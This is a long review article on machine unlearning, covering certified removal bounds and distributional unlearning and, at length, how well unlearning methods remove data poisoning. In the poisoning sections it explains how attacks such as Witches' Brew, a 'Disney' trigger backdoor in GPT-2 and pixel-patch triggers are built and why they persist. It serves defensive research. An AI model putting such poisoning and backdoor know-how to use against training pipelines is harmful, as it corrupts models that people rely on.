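$G$ limits the gradient of any one sample, and $\lambda_R$ is the smallest curvature of the loss on the retain set. The older analysis uses $\lambda$, the smallest curvature that any dataset could produce. If $\lambda_R$ is ten times $\lambda$, the new analysis requires 1,000 times less noise. Heinzler and colleagues compared the two noise levels using logistic regression on MNIST's handwritten digits, with each image compressed to between 15 and 50 numbers. When the penalty on large weights was weak, accuracy with the new noise level was close to that of retraining, while the old level reduced the classifier to nearly random guesses.

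Biased deletion could undo some of this gain, because $\lambda_R$ depends on how much the retained samples vary in every direction. If only the cat photographs varied in a certain feature, deleting most of them would flatten the loss in that direction and push $\lambda_R$ back towards $\lambda$. The bound also grows with the square of $m$, so deleting ten times as many samples requires about a hundred times the noise.

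Bounds can also be loose for methods that don't use Newton steps. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested existing bounds for removing several samples at once and found that they didn't distinguish between forget sets that took different numbers of steps to unlearn in practice. The paper calls a tight analysis an open problem.

### Several short steps instead of one long one

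Neural networks add the complication that their loss can curve downwards, in which case a plain Newton step may head for a maximum. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues dealt with this in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* by adding a damping term, $\lambda I$, to the Hessian. A large enough $\lambda$ makes the approximation curve upwards in every direction. The method still takes only one step, though, and Guo and Cao replace that step with several short ones. They use a trust region, a standard technique in optimisation that limits each step to a ball in which the approximation seems reliable. The method starts at the original weights and repeats these steps:

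1. Calculate the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on the retain set and build a damped quadratic approximation around the current weights.
2. Set the largest allowed step to the current radius or $\lVert g_t \rVert / L_t$, whichever is smaller. $L_t$ limits how fast the gradient can change inside the ball.
3. Find the step within that limit that minimises the approximation. This requires only products of the Hessian with vectors, so the developer never has to store the full matrix.
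4. Divide the actual fall in the loss by the fall that the approximation predicted. If the ratio is below 0.1, discard the step and halve the radius. If it is at least 0.9, keep the step and double the radius. Otherwise keep the step and leave the radius alone.

Guo and Cao allow five rounds on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. After the last round, the developer bounds the remaining distance to the retrained model and adds the noise.

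An extreme case shows the effect of limiting the step. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 photographs are cats and the company deletes 9,000 of the others, raising the share of cats from 1% to 10%. The one-weight classifier's loss curves very little at 1%, so a full Newton step moves the predicted probability of a cat from 1% to 98.9%. The approximation predicts that the loss will fall by 0.41, but it rises by 3.59, so the trust-region method would reject the step. With a radius of 1, which is Guo and Cao's starting value, the probability moves from 1% to 2.7%. The loss falls by 0.083, close to the predicted 0.085, so the method keeps the step and doubles the radius.

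The ball also allows a smaller smoothness constant. The gradient in this example can change at a rate of up to 0.25 somewhere on the line, but inside the first ball the rate never exceeds 0.026. Guo and Cao want the noise to depend on constants like the second one. Their bound on the remaining distance after $T$ accepted steps is

$$\lVert \tilde{w} - \hat{w} \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,(f(w_0)-f(\hat{w}))}{\mu}}\left(1 - \frac{0.1\,\kappa\tau\mu}{L_{\max}}\right)^{T/2}.$$

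Here $f$ is the damped loss on the retain set, $w_0$ is the starting point, $\mu$ is the smallest curvature along the way, and $L_{\max}$ is the largest of the local constants. Both $\kappa$ and $\tau$ are at most 1; $\kappa$ describes how accurately the method solves step 3, and $\tau$ describes how tightly it limits the step.

This bound shrinks slowly. Since $\mu$ can't exceed $L_{\max}$, the bracket is never below 0.9, and ten steps reduce the bound at best to $0.9^5$, or 59%, of its starting value. The actual steps may get much closer to the retrained model, but a developer who relies on this formula has to add enough noise to cover the largest distance the bound allows.

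### How far the tests support it

Guo and Cao compared their method with Zhang and colleagues' damped Newton step on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They measured how far each unlearned model's F1 score fell below a retrained model's. Because each picture has one label, their version of F1 equals accuracy. In all the tests, the "posterior KL", a measure of how much the deletions shifted the data, was 0.104.

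| Data and network | Gap, Newton step | Gap, trust region | Time, Newton step | Time, trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three-layer network | 4.18 points | 1.37 points | 14 s | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10, three-layer convolutional network | 9.28 points | 3.15 points | 48 s | 158 s |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 11.20 points | 4.09 points | 105 s | 355 s |

The gap is about a third as large in each case, and the method takes more than three times as long. Guo and Cao say it is still faster than retraining, but they don't list retraining times.

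Each method was compared with its own retrained baseline, which somewhat exaggerates the difference between them. On CIFAR-10, the baseline was 78.43 for the Newton step and 76.79 for the trust region. Measured against the higher baseline, the trust-region gap would be 4.79 points instead of 3.15, still about half the Newton step's gap of 9.28. The trust-region model also scored higher after unlearning, at 73.64 compared with 69.15. The networks are small by current standards, but the trust region's advantage is probably real on these datasets.

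The size of the shift is harder to pin down. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For class shares $q_i$ after the deletion and $p_i$ before it, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Removing one of ten equal classes raises each remaining class's share from 1/10 to 1/9, so the divergence is $\ln(10/9)$, about 0.105. If "posterior KL" means this divergence, the tests shift the data about as much as deleting an entire class would. Guo and Cao give no formula, but they describe the measure as the divergence between the two models' training sets, and their example settings concentrate the deletions on two of the ten classes.

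The class-share reading fits CIFAR-10 reasonably well, since deleting 4,000 images from each of two classes gives a divergence of 0.098. On MNIST, which has 6,000 images per class, the same 8,000 deletions give only about 0.06. According to the text, the number of deletions was adjusted to keep the divergence equal across datasets, but the list of settings gives 8,000 for both. Either the list is wrong for MNIST or the divergence is not calculated from class shares.

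Guo and Cao also try to rule out the number of deletions as the cause of the gaps. They report that up to 10,000 random deletions changed the F1 gap by less than 0.00001%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a single changed prediction moves the score by 0.01 percentage points. A difference as small as the one reported would require exactly the same number of correct answers every time. The accompanying table lists KL divergences instead of F1 scores, so the figure may refer to those.

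The guarantee has weaker support than the accuracy results. The paper reports no $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ or $\sigma$ for the tests, so a reader can't tell how strong a certificate came with the 3.15-point gap. The proof also measures the distance to the minimum of the damped loss, while a company would normally retrain without damping. The CIFAR-10 settings list a certification penalty of 20, which is 40,000 times the penalty in ordinary training. If this penalty is the damping in the proof, the damped minimum could be far from the retrained model.

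The smoothness constants are also estimates. The method starts with a few rounds of power iteration, which approaches the largest curvature from below. At each later step, it keeps or raises the estimate. The proof, however, requires an upper bound on the curvature that holds throughout every ball. If the estimate is too low, the developer adds too little noise, which improves accuracy but invalidates the certificate without any warning. Guo and Cao also ran a membership inference attack, but the results of such attacks are harder to interpret when the data have shifted.

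### Removing a whole distribution on purpose

Sometimes a developer deletes data in order to change the distribution. A company may have to remove an entire kind of data, such as spam messages or one website's posts, and deleting a few flagged samples leaves most of that data's influence in place. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) ask how few samples the company can delete and still remove the influence of the whole group. Their method requires fewer deletions, but the model must still be retrained on the edited data.

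Let $p_1$ be the unwanted distribution, $p_2$ the one to keep, and $p$ the distribution of the edited data. The two conditions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p) \ge r \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p) \le s.$$

The edited data $p$ must differ from the unwanted data $p_1$ by at least $r$ and from the data worth keeping $p_2$ by at most $s$, both measured in KL divergence. Allouah and colleagues work out the exact trade-off for two bell curves with the same width. Any $r$ up to $D = \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$ is possible with $s = 0$, because $p$ can equal $p_2$. Beyond that, the smallest possible $s$ is $(\sqrt{r}-\sqrt{D})^2$. For example, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred on 0 and 2, then $D = 2$. Raising $r$ to 4.5 means centring $p$ on 3, which also moves it away from the good data and raises $s$ to 0.5.

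The conditions also bound the prediction error of a model retrained on the edited data. Its extra loss is at most $s$ on the kept distribution. On the unwanted distribution, it is at least $r$ minus the divergence between the two distributions' inputs, ignoring labels. Subtracting this divergence can make the lower bound too weak to guarantee any extra loss. If the unwanted pictures look different from the rest but follow the same labelling rules, the model may still classify them correctly.

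To choose the samples, the developer calculates the average of the kept data and deletes the unwanted samples furthest from it. Suppose the kept data average 0 and four unwanted points lie at 1, 2, 3 and 6. Together they add 12 to the sum of all the data. Deleting the point at 6 removes half of that, while deleting one at random removes a quarter on average. If all four points were near 50, it would hardly matter which one was deleted first.

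The table shows the share of unwanted samples that Allouah and colleagues had to delete to get halfway on their measure of removal. For the real datasets, halfway means halving the model's accuracy or recall on the unwanted kind of data. The theory also predicts that selecting which samples to delete requires fewer deletions than choosing them at random. Ignoring constants, and provided the two distributions are close, bringing $s$ down to 0.01 requires deleting 90% of the unwanted samples at random but 68% with selection.

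| Unwanted data | Random | Selected | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve half a standard deviation from the kept one | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| Bell curve five standard deviations away | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| Profane comments | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Cats in CIFAR-10 | 80% | 50% | 38% |

The savings on real data are modest, and they are for the best of several scoring rules on each dataset. For the cat pictures, random removal required about 1.6 times as many deletions as the best rule, which also considered how typical each picture was of cats, and about 1.3 times as many as the simpler rule from the theory. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at around 82%.

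Deleting half of CIFAR-10's cats reduces their share of the data from 10% to 5.3%, as in the example of the 10,000 photographs. The class-share divergence is the same whether the company deletes that half at random or selects it. But deleting the selected half halved the model's accuracy on cats, while random deletion had to remove 80% of them to do the same. Class-share divergence therefore doesn't measure the full effect of a biased deletion on a model.

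The method doesn't work if everyone in the unwanted group asks for their data to be erased, because half of the cat photographs stay in the training data. The rule deletes the most distinctive photographs first, so it keeps the data of the people whose pictures look most like the rest of the collection.

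## Removing poison when every poisoned sample is known

When a company has found every poisoned sample in its training data, the forget set is exactly the poison (α is 1) and the retain set is clean, so a model retrained on the retain set carries no trace of the attack. The only reason not to retrain is the computation it takes. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether approximate methods can match retraining with less computation.

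Pawelczyk and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. In most tests they poisoned about 1.5% of the training data. They gave each unlearning method the complete list of poisoned samples and at most 10% of the computation used for the original training. They consider this budget generous, because even a tenth of the training of a large model takes a lot of time and money.

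They tested eight methods. Further training on the retain set, gradient ascent on the forget set, SCRUB and SSD work as described in the first section. NegGrad+ combines further training and gradient ascent in a single loss. Noisy gradient descent adds random noise to each step of further training. CFk and EUk change only the three layers nearest the output. CFk continues training those layers on the retain set, and EUk resets them to random weights and trains them again.

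### Targeted poison

The image attack is known as Witches' Brew, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) also tests against it. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to classify one photograph of a truck as a dog. The attacker uses a clean model to calculate the gradient that would teach it this mistake, then takes 750 photographs of real dogs and adjusts their pixels until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. No pixel changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. When a company trains a model on these photographs to recognise dogs, the training also moves the weights towards classifying the truck as a dog.

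Further training, CFk and EUk generally preserved the classifier's accuracy but removed little or none of this poison. NegGrad+ never came close to removing it. Gradient ascent removed some of it, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by well over 10 percentage points.

The labels probably explain much of that damage. All 750 photographs are correctly labelled as dogs, so raising the loss on them makes the classifier worse at recognising dogs in general. The truck isn't in the forget set, so the method doesn't directly target its misclassification.

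Pawelczyk and colleagues tried the targeted poisoning attack on 100 randomly chosen targets and report that it failed in 71.2% of cases, before any unlearning. (A count out of 100 can't give exactly 71.2%, so they may have averaged several runs.) Their results on targeted poison therefore come from roughly 30% of the targets.

A company in this position would also find it hard to check whether unlearning had removed the poison's effect. It knows which 750 photographs to remove, but the list doesn't show which truck the attacker targeted. Accuracy on ordinary pictures looks normal both before and after unlearning.

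### The backdoor in GPT-2

For the text attack, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the trigger word "Disney", which appears in 355 (about 1.4%) of the training reviews. They changed the answers for those reviews so that the model learned to reply "Disney" instead of giving the sentiment. They then measured how often it replied "Disney" to the 58 test reviews that contain the word.

Further training and CFk again had little effect. EUk did worse. After it reset the last three layers and trained them for up to one epoch (one pass over the data), GPT-2's accuracy was 0%, and the attack's measured success was still 100%. The budget allowed only one epoch because the original fine-tuning took ten, and one was evidently too few to rebuild the layers that EUk had reset.

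Pawelczyk and colleagues limited GPT-2's input to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) per review to save computation. They note that a longer limit would make the attack much stronger, so a real backdoor of this kind could be harder to remove than the one they tested.

### Indiscriminate poison

Approximate methods did better against poison that lowers accuracy on everything. The table gives the results for 750 poisoned photographs and the share of the lost accuracy each method recovered.

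| CIFAR-10 classifier | Test accuracy | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.67% | 0% |
| After SCRUB | 85.48% | 50% |
| After ten epochs of further training | 87.71% | 80% |
| Retrained | 89.24% | 100% |

On a test set of 10,000 pictures, the poison caused 757 extra errors, and further training on clean data corrected 604 of them. CFk and EUk also train only on clean data, but they made the damage worse, possibly because both leave the earlier layers unchanged after the poisoned training.

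Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against this attack, but their table shows it recovering half of the lost accuracy. The table is probably more reliable because it is more specific. SCRUB still did worse than further training, a much simpler method that doesn't use the forget set.

This poison is also less realistic than the others. Pawelczyk and colleagues let the attacker change each picture by any amount, because they otherwise found it hard to do serious damage with so few samples. A person looking through the data might notice such pictures immediately. Creating the poison took about a week of computing, compared with half an hour for the targeted attack.

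### Does poison move the weights too far?

As one of two explanations for these failures, Pawelczyk and colleagues propose that poison moves the weights much further than ordinary samples do, so a method limited to a few steps stops before it has undone the change.

To test this, they used a clean ResNet-18 to turn each CIFAR-10 picture into 4,096 numbers and trained a logistic regression classifier on those numbers. Deleting 384 poisoned samples moved the weights further than deleting 384 random ones. In a separate test on artificial data, they had to delete 3,200 clean samples to move the weights as far as deleting 1,000 poisoned ones did. Those 3,200 samples all came from the half of the data that followed one of two labelling rules, and such a biased deletion should move the weights further than a random one of the same size. A random deletion would therefore probably have to be even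 larger to match the effect of the poison.

There is fairly good evidence that poison moves the weights further, but distance alone does not seem to explain the failures. In the earlier example of an average, each step of gradient descent cut the remaining error by a tenth, so starting three times as far away would add only about ten steps. Ten epochs on CIFAR-10 are thousands of steps, yet the targeted poison kept almost all of its effect.

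### Directions that clean data doesn't reach

The other explanation is that poison moves the weights in directions that barely affect the loss on clean data, so further training on that data does little to move them back.

Consider a linear model with two weights that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the loss is half the squared error. The clean data consist of the input $(1, 0)$ with the label 1. An attacker adds the input $(0, 1)$ with the label 5. Trained from zero on both, the model learns $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 5$. The company then discovers the poison, deletes it and continues training on the clean data. The gradient of the clean loss is

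$$(w_1 - 1,\; 0).$$

The first entry is already zero because the model fits the clean data perfectly. The second is zero whatever $w_2$ is, because the clean input has a zero in that position. Further training therefore never changes $w_2$ from 5. Retraining from zero leaves $w_2$ at 0 for the same reason. Both models predict 1 on the clean input, but on the input $(1, 1)$ the poisoned model predicts 6 and the retrained one predicts 1.

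Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, eventually removes the poison. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies $w_2$ by $1 - 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.999$. After 1,000 steps, $w_2$ has fallen from 5 to $5 \times 0.999^{1000}$, or about 1.8.

The experiments used much weaker settings. Pawelczyk and colleagues continued training on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.0005, and momentum that makes each step about ten times as effective. If each batch held 128 images, ten epochs would take about 3,850 steps, and a value that started at 5 would end at about 4.9. A company could choose a larger step size or stronger decay, but both also disturb the weights needed to fit the clean data.

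The backdoor in GPT-2 is a realistic version of this example. Every training review that mentions Disney is poisoned, so no review in the retain set contains the word. Further training on that set provides almost no training signal to change how the model responds to "Disney".

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the explanation on 10,000 artificial data points with 1,000 features each. The first 50 features had a variance of 1 and determined the labels, while the other 950 had a variance of only 0.0001. They added 1,000 samples of indiscriminate poison and calculated the direction in which the weights would have to move to turn the poisoned model into the clean one. This direction was at right angles to the steps that gradient descent takes on clean data, so those steps brought the model no closer to the clean one.

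Gradient descent corrects an error in a weight at a speed proportional to the variance of the feature that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, an error in one of the first 50 weights halves in about 7 steps, while an error in one of the other 950 takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

But this test was rather favourable to the explanation, because the data had 950 nearly empty features for the poison to use. Each weight in a deep network affects many features, so clean photographs probably reach more of the directions that matter. The ResNet-18 results also suggest this, since further training recovered 80% of the accuracy lost on real photographs to indiscriminate poison, the kind used in the artificial test. However, other weights may have compensated for the damage without removing the poison's own effect. The explanation seems to fit backdoors and targeted poison better, because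 they can leave ordinary accuracy untouched.

Methods that use the forget set can reach the missing direction, but they may not stop at the right point. Suppose the original training ended with $w_2$ at 4.99 instead of 5. Gradient ascent on the poison, again with a step size of 0.1, increases the distance from 5 by 10% at every step. After 65 steps $w_2$ is 0.1, which is almost right, but after 80 steps it is −15.5. If training had ended at 5.01, gradient ascent would have pushed the weight up instead of down.

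A Newton step does much better in this example. With the decay of 0.01, the gradient in the second position is $0.01\,w_2$ and the curvature is 0.01. The step subtracts the gradient divided by the curvature, which is $w_2$ itself, so it removes the poison at once. For a deep network, a Newton step is less accurate and harder to compute, and none of the eight methods takes one.

### Flipped labels and visible triggers

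Against other attacks, approximate methods have a better record. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, among them full retraining and sharded training, and its tests included two kinds of poison. It too used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 and assumed that the company had identified all the poison.

The label-flipping attack swapped labels between pairs of classes. The larger version changed 5,000 labels, 500 in each of the ten classes, and the smaller version changed 2,500. An unlearning method had to restore accuracy and stop the model from giving the poisoned pictures the wrong labels it had memorised. The backdoor attack put a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the bottom-right corner of 5,000 pictures and relabelled them as class zero.

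The table shows how seven of the methods did.

| Method | What it does | 2,500 flipped labels | 5,000 flipped labels | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Pushes the student away from the teacher on the forget set | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Unrolling | Adds back the gradients of the forget set, calculated at the initial weights | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| SalUn | Trains the weights that matter most to the forget set on random labels | Worked | Worked | Worked |
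| ℓ1-sparsity | Removes many weights, then trains on the retain set while keeping the network sparse | Wrong labels remained | Best balance | Worked |
| PGU | Changes the weights only in directions that matter little to the retain set | Wrong labels remained | Accuracy fell | Worked |
| FCS | Evens out the predictions on the forget set, then trains on the retain set | Worked | Worked | Attack still succeeded 35% of the time |
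| NIU | Resets the output layer, adds noise to random layers and trains again | Worked | Not among the effective methods | Attack still succeeded often |

The best backdoor success rate that unlearning can achieve is about 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to class zero and even a retrained model puts them there. After FCS, the backdoor still succeeded at about three and a half times that rate. L-CODEC, which applies a Newton update only to selected weights, had the worst result. In the backdoor test, its model put nearly every picture in class zero, so ordinary accuracy was 10% and the attack succeeded almost every time.

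FCS and NIU were among the best methods against 2,500 flipped labels but among the few that failed against the backdoor. ℓ1-sparsity did better with 5,000 flipped labels than with 2,500, although more poison ought to be harder to remove. A company can't assume that a method that worked against one attack will work against another, or even against a larger version of the same attack.

PGU's mixed record fits the explanation about directions. PGU changes the weights only in directions that don't matter for clean pictures, so it can remove the effect of a white patch, which rarely appears in them. A mislabelled photograph of a cat is unusual only in its label, so its effect on the weights overlaps with that of correctly labelled cats, in the directions PGU leaves unchanged.

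The visible patch may also explain why most methods removed this backdoor while Witches' Brew survived. All 5,000 pictures in the forget set carry the patch that the attacker will later use as the trigger, so any method that changes the model's response to those pictures also changes its response to the trigger.

SSD shows the same contrast. It was among the methods that removed the patch backdoor in Li and colleagues' tests, and *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) built on it to remove triggers when a company has found only part of the poison. But in Pawelczyk and colleagues' noise-based audit, SSD failed at every setting they tried. They attribute the difference to the attacks, and describe their own as more adversarial.

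### When partial removal may be enough

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods show "some signs of being useful" against poison but offer limited benefit over retraining. The size of the benefit depends on the attack and the company's needs.

The case for approximate unlearning is strongest when the poison only lowers accuracy. Further training brought the poisoned classifier's accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points of a retrained one's, with a tenth of the computation. A company that sorts holiday photographs might reasonably accept that result. It can also measure the improvement on clean test pictures and train for more epochs if the gap is still too wide.

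A visible backdoor is also a promising case. SCRUB, Unrolling and SalUn succeeded in all of Li and colleagues' poison tests. Removing 1,000 ordinary photographs took them 3%, 4% and 8% of the time needed for retraining, respectively. The company can check the result and tune the method by putting the patch on clean pictures and counting how many the model puts in class zero. Tuning may matter a lot, since Li and colleagues used a rate of 0.00003 for one gradient-based method in the poison tests and at least 0.04 in the others.

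But an attacker can still use a weakened backdoor. If it succeeds on 35% of pictures, someone who can submit several will soon find one that works. Targeted poison may be aimed at a single picture, and the company can't test whether the attack still works without knowing which picture that is. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, as in face recognition at a border, retraining is the safer choice.

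Sharded training would also remove any of these attacks, but it saves little time on large deletions. Li and colleagues tried it with five shards and found that removing 1,000 photographs took 96.5% as long as full retraining. The sharded model was also less accurate before any deletion, at 83.8% compared with 93.2% for an ordinary model.

A company could also repair the poisoned model with approximate unlearning and use it until a retrained model is ready. With the budget that Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed, the repair would add at most 10% to the computation for retraining.

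## When only part of the bad data has been found

Every method compared in the previous section received a complete list of the poisoned samples. A company that collects its photographs from the internet will rarely have such a list. Suppose 500 of its 50,000 training photographs carry the white-pixel backdoor, and its staff carefully check a random tenth of the collection. They will find about 50 of the 500, which become the forget set. α is then about 0.1, and the other 450 or so stay in the retain set.

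This is a case of corrective unlearning, because the company has to undo the harm done by all 500 photographs with a list of only 50. The main measure of success that Goel and colleagues use is corrected accuracy,

$$\Pr[M(x) = y \mid x \in A],$$

where $M$ is the unlearned model, $y$ is the true label of the input $x$, and $A$ is the set of inputs that the bad data affected. For the backdoor, this means putting white pixels on test photographs and counting how many the classifier still gets right. The same probability for inputs outside $A$ shows whether the correction has damaged the rest of the model.

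Corrected accuracy is stricter than checking whether an attack still works. If the classifier stops putting trucks with white pixels into class zero and labels them as frogs instead, the attack has failed, but corrected accuracy on those trucks is still zero.

To compare methods, Goel and colleagues suggest finding the smallest α at which a method's corrected accuracy reaches, say, 90% of what retraining achieves when α is 1. This works only if someone knows which inputs the bad data affected, which is rarely the case after a targeted attack. Indiscriminate poison leaves no unaffected inputs to compare.

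### Is the retrained model still the right target?

Goel and colleagues argue that it is not, and their argument has four steps:

1. Inspectors find only some of the bad samples.
2. The samples they miss stay in the retain set.
3. A model trained on the retain set learns the same fault from the missed samples.
4. The retrained model therefore still has the fault, and so will any unlearning method that imitates it well.

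Inspectors will almost certainly miss some bad samples in a large collection. If they check photographs at random and recognise every bad one they see, α is the share of the collection they have checked. To reach an α of 0.8, the company's staff would have to look at 40,000 photographs. They could look at far fewer if the bad samples shared an obvious mark. Anyone who noticed the white pixels in 50 photographs could write a short program to look for them in the rest. Goel and colleagues set this possibility aside because they want methods that work when the developer doesn't know what kind of manipulation took place.

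The missed samples stay in the retain set unless the company also deletes data it hasn't identified as bad. Every photograph with the backdoor is labelled as class zero, so deleting everything with that label would remove all the poison, but the retrained model would be unable to recognise class zero.

The third step is the uncertain one, and only experiments can settle it, because it depends on what kind of bad data remains and how much.

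They also assume that the bad samples found are a uniform random draw from all the bad samples. Carefully inspecting randomly chosen photographs would produce such a draw, but they also mention finding bad data through tip-offs and automated defences, which probably wouldn't. A tip-off might expose only one of an attacker's accounts. If half of the poisoned photographs had white pixels and the other half had a faint pattern, the staff might find all of the first half and none of the second. α would then be 0.5, but the forget set would contain no photographs with the faint pattern.

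The assumption hardly matters in Goel and colleagues' backdoor test, because all the poisoned images have the same trigger pixels and the same label, so any 50 of them are about as informative as any other 50. Their results may be too optimistic for an attack that mixes several kinds of poison.

### A backdoor and two confused classes

Goel and colleagues ran two tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. In the backdoor test they poisoned 1% of the training data, or 500 images. In the other test they swapped labels between two classes, affecting 5,000 images in CIFAR-10 (half of all the cats and dogs) and 500 images of maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the bad samples, in steps of 10%, and measured accuracy on new images.

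*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the class-confusion test to expose incomplete unlearning. Only the forget set teaches the model to mix up the two classes, so a model that still mixes them up much more than a retrained one has not unlearned that set. The test measures targeted error, which counts only mistakes between the two classes. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has an error of 90% but a targeted error of 10%. Targeted error on the mislabelled training images shows whether the model retains particular wrong labels, and on new images it shows whether the confusion has spread.

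With retraining, corrected accuracy rose steadily as α increased in the class confusion test, but in the backdoor test retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found about 80% of the poisoned images.

A count of what remains in CIFAR-10's retain set helps to explain the difference:

| α | Poisoned images left | Poisoned images left with a class-zero label | Cats left with a "dog" label |
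|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 100% | 9% |

Once the developer removes any of the mislabelled cats, most of the remaining cats have the right label, and that majority grows as more are removed. But however many of the backdoor's poisoned images the developer removes, all the others still link the white pixels to class zero, and ordinary images provide almost no evidence against that link.

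Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, repeated both tests on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad images and added a third, with random wrong labels. They give a similar explanation, that a few examples are enough to teach the model a regular pattern such as a trigger, which it then applies to every new input with that trigger. A random wrong label mostly harms the model's answer for that image. Retraining on a partly cleaned dataset therefore fails more suddenly when the bad data is more regular. With ordinary label noise, *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) found that removing only part of the bad samples still brought substantial gains.

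### What the 80% figure means

If the developer finds and removes 80% of the 500 poisoned images (α = 0.8), 100 remain. Those 100 are only 0.2% of the training data, but they were enough to keep the backdoor working. Retraining on the remaining data is equivalent to training a new model under a smaller attack of the same kind, so the number of poisoned images left probably matters more than the share found.

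Goel and colleagues also tried poisoning only 100 images and report similar trends, but in the caption to their plots they make the claim about 80% only for the attacks with 500 and 1,000 images. With 100 poisoned images, finding 80% would leave 20, and retraining may start to help when a smaller share has been found.

Results from other tests of small attacks differ slightly. In an experiment with 100 bad samples from a different image collection, Schoepf and colleagues found that methods worked against the backdoor down to lower values of α. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that existing methods often performed poorly when α was low, although their own method worked from α = 0.1.

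If about 100 poisoned images are enough to keep a backdoor working, the share a developer has to find rises with the size of the attack, from more than 90% of 1,000 poisoned images to more than 99% of 10,000. The number that keeps a backdoor working surely depends on the trigger, the model and the dataset, so 80% is not a safe target for other cases.

The methods that train on the retain set had much the same trouble as retraining. Further training and SCRUB both did poorly against the backdoor when α was low. SCRUB did better than further training there, but worse on class confusion. Goel and colleagues also tested a "bad teacher" method, which trains the model to copy an untrained network's answers on the forget set and its own earlier answers on the retain set. This failed both tests. It trains the model to give random answers on the forget set, where the company wants correct ones, and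 to keep answering class zero on the 450 missed photographs, which are still in the retain set.

### How selective synaptic dampening works

SSD, the damping method of Foster and colleagues, was the exception. It starts by measuring how important each weight is to a set of samples $S$. For each sample, it calculates the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, squares it and takes the average, $F_i(S)$. A large value means that a small change to weight $i$ would have a large effect on the model's predictions for those samples. SSD then compares the weight's importance to the forget set with its importance to the whole training set:

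$$r_i = \frac{F_i(\text{forget set})}{F_i(\text{training set})}.$$

If $r_i$ is no higher than a threshold $t$, the weight stays as it is. If $r_i$ is above the threshold, SSD multiplies the weight by

$$\beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{c}{r_i},\, 1\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that the developer chooses. Suppose $t$ and $c$ are both 50. A weight with a ratio of 60 keeps 83% of its value, while one with a ratio of 800 keeps only 6%. With $c = 5$, they would keep 8% and 0.6%. The upper limit of 1 ensures that no weight grows.

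Foster and colleagues considered setting every selected weight to zero. That would treat a weight just above the threshold the same as one far above it, so the developer would need a high threshold to protect the rest of the model, and SSD would make the model forget less.

The company calculates the denominator over the whole training set because it needs to do this only once and can delete the data afterwards. If the forget set is small, the retain set would give almost the same value.

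SSD never trains on the retain set, so the missed photographs can't reintroduce the backdoor. They do lower SSD's ratio for the weights behind the backdoor, because they add to the denominator, but SSD still found those weights in Goel and colleagues' test. Given only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, it recovered corrected accuracy on pictures with the white pixels.

The table shows how much each method changed accuracy on unaffected inputs, in percentage points, averaged over all values of α. Before unlearning, accuracy was 90.5% in the CIFAR-10 backdoor test and 73.8% in the CIFAR-100 one.

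| Method | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, CIFAR-100 | Confusion, CIFAR-10 | Confusion, CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.44 | −0.01 | 49.9 |
| Further training | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.31 | 10.5 |
| SCRUB | +0.69 | +0.09 | −3.27 | −0.06 | 16.9 |
| Bad teacher | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 | 33.2 |
| SSD | −8.94 | −3.25 | −1.63 | −5.43 | 1.8 |

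SSD is by far the fastest method, but on CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures, from 9.5% to about 18.4%. Many companies would find that unacceptable, though SSD might do as an emergency measure if an attacker were already using the backdoor.

On class confusion, SSD failed completely. It never improved on the original model's corrected accuracy, even when the developer had found every mislabelled image.

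### Why SSD failed on class confusion

Goel and colleagues suggest that a backdoor depends on a few weights, which connect the white pixels to class zero. Shrinking those weights breaks the connection. But the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many weights, none of which matters much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data.

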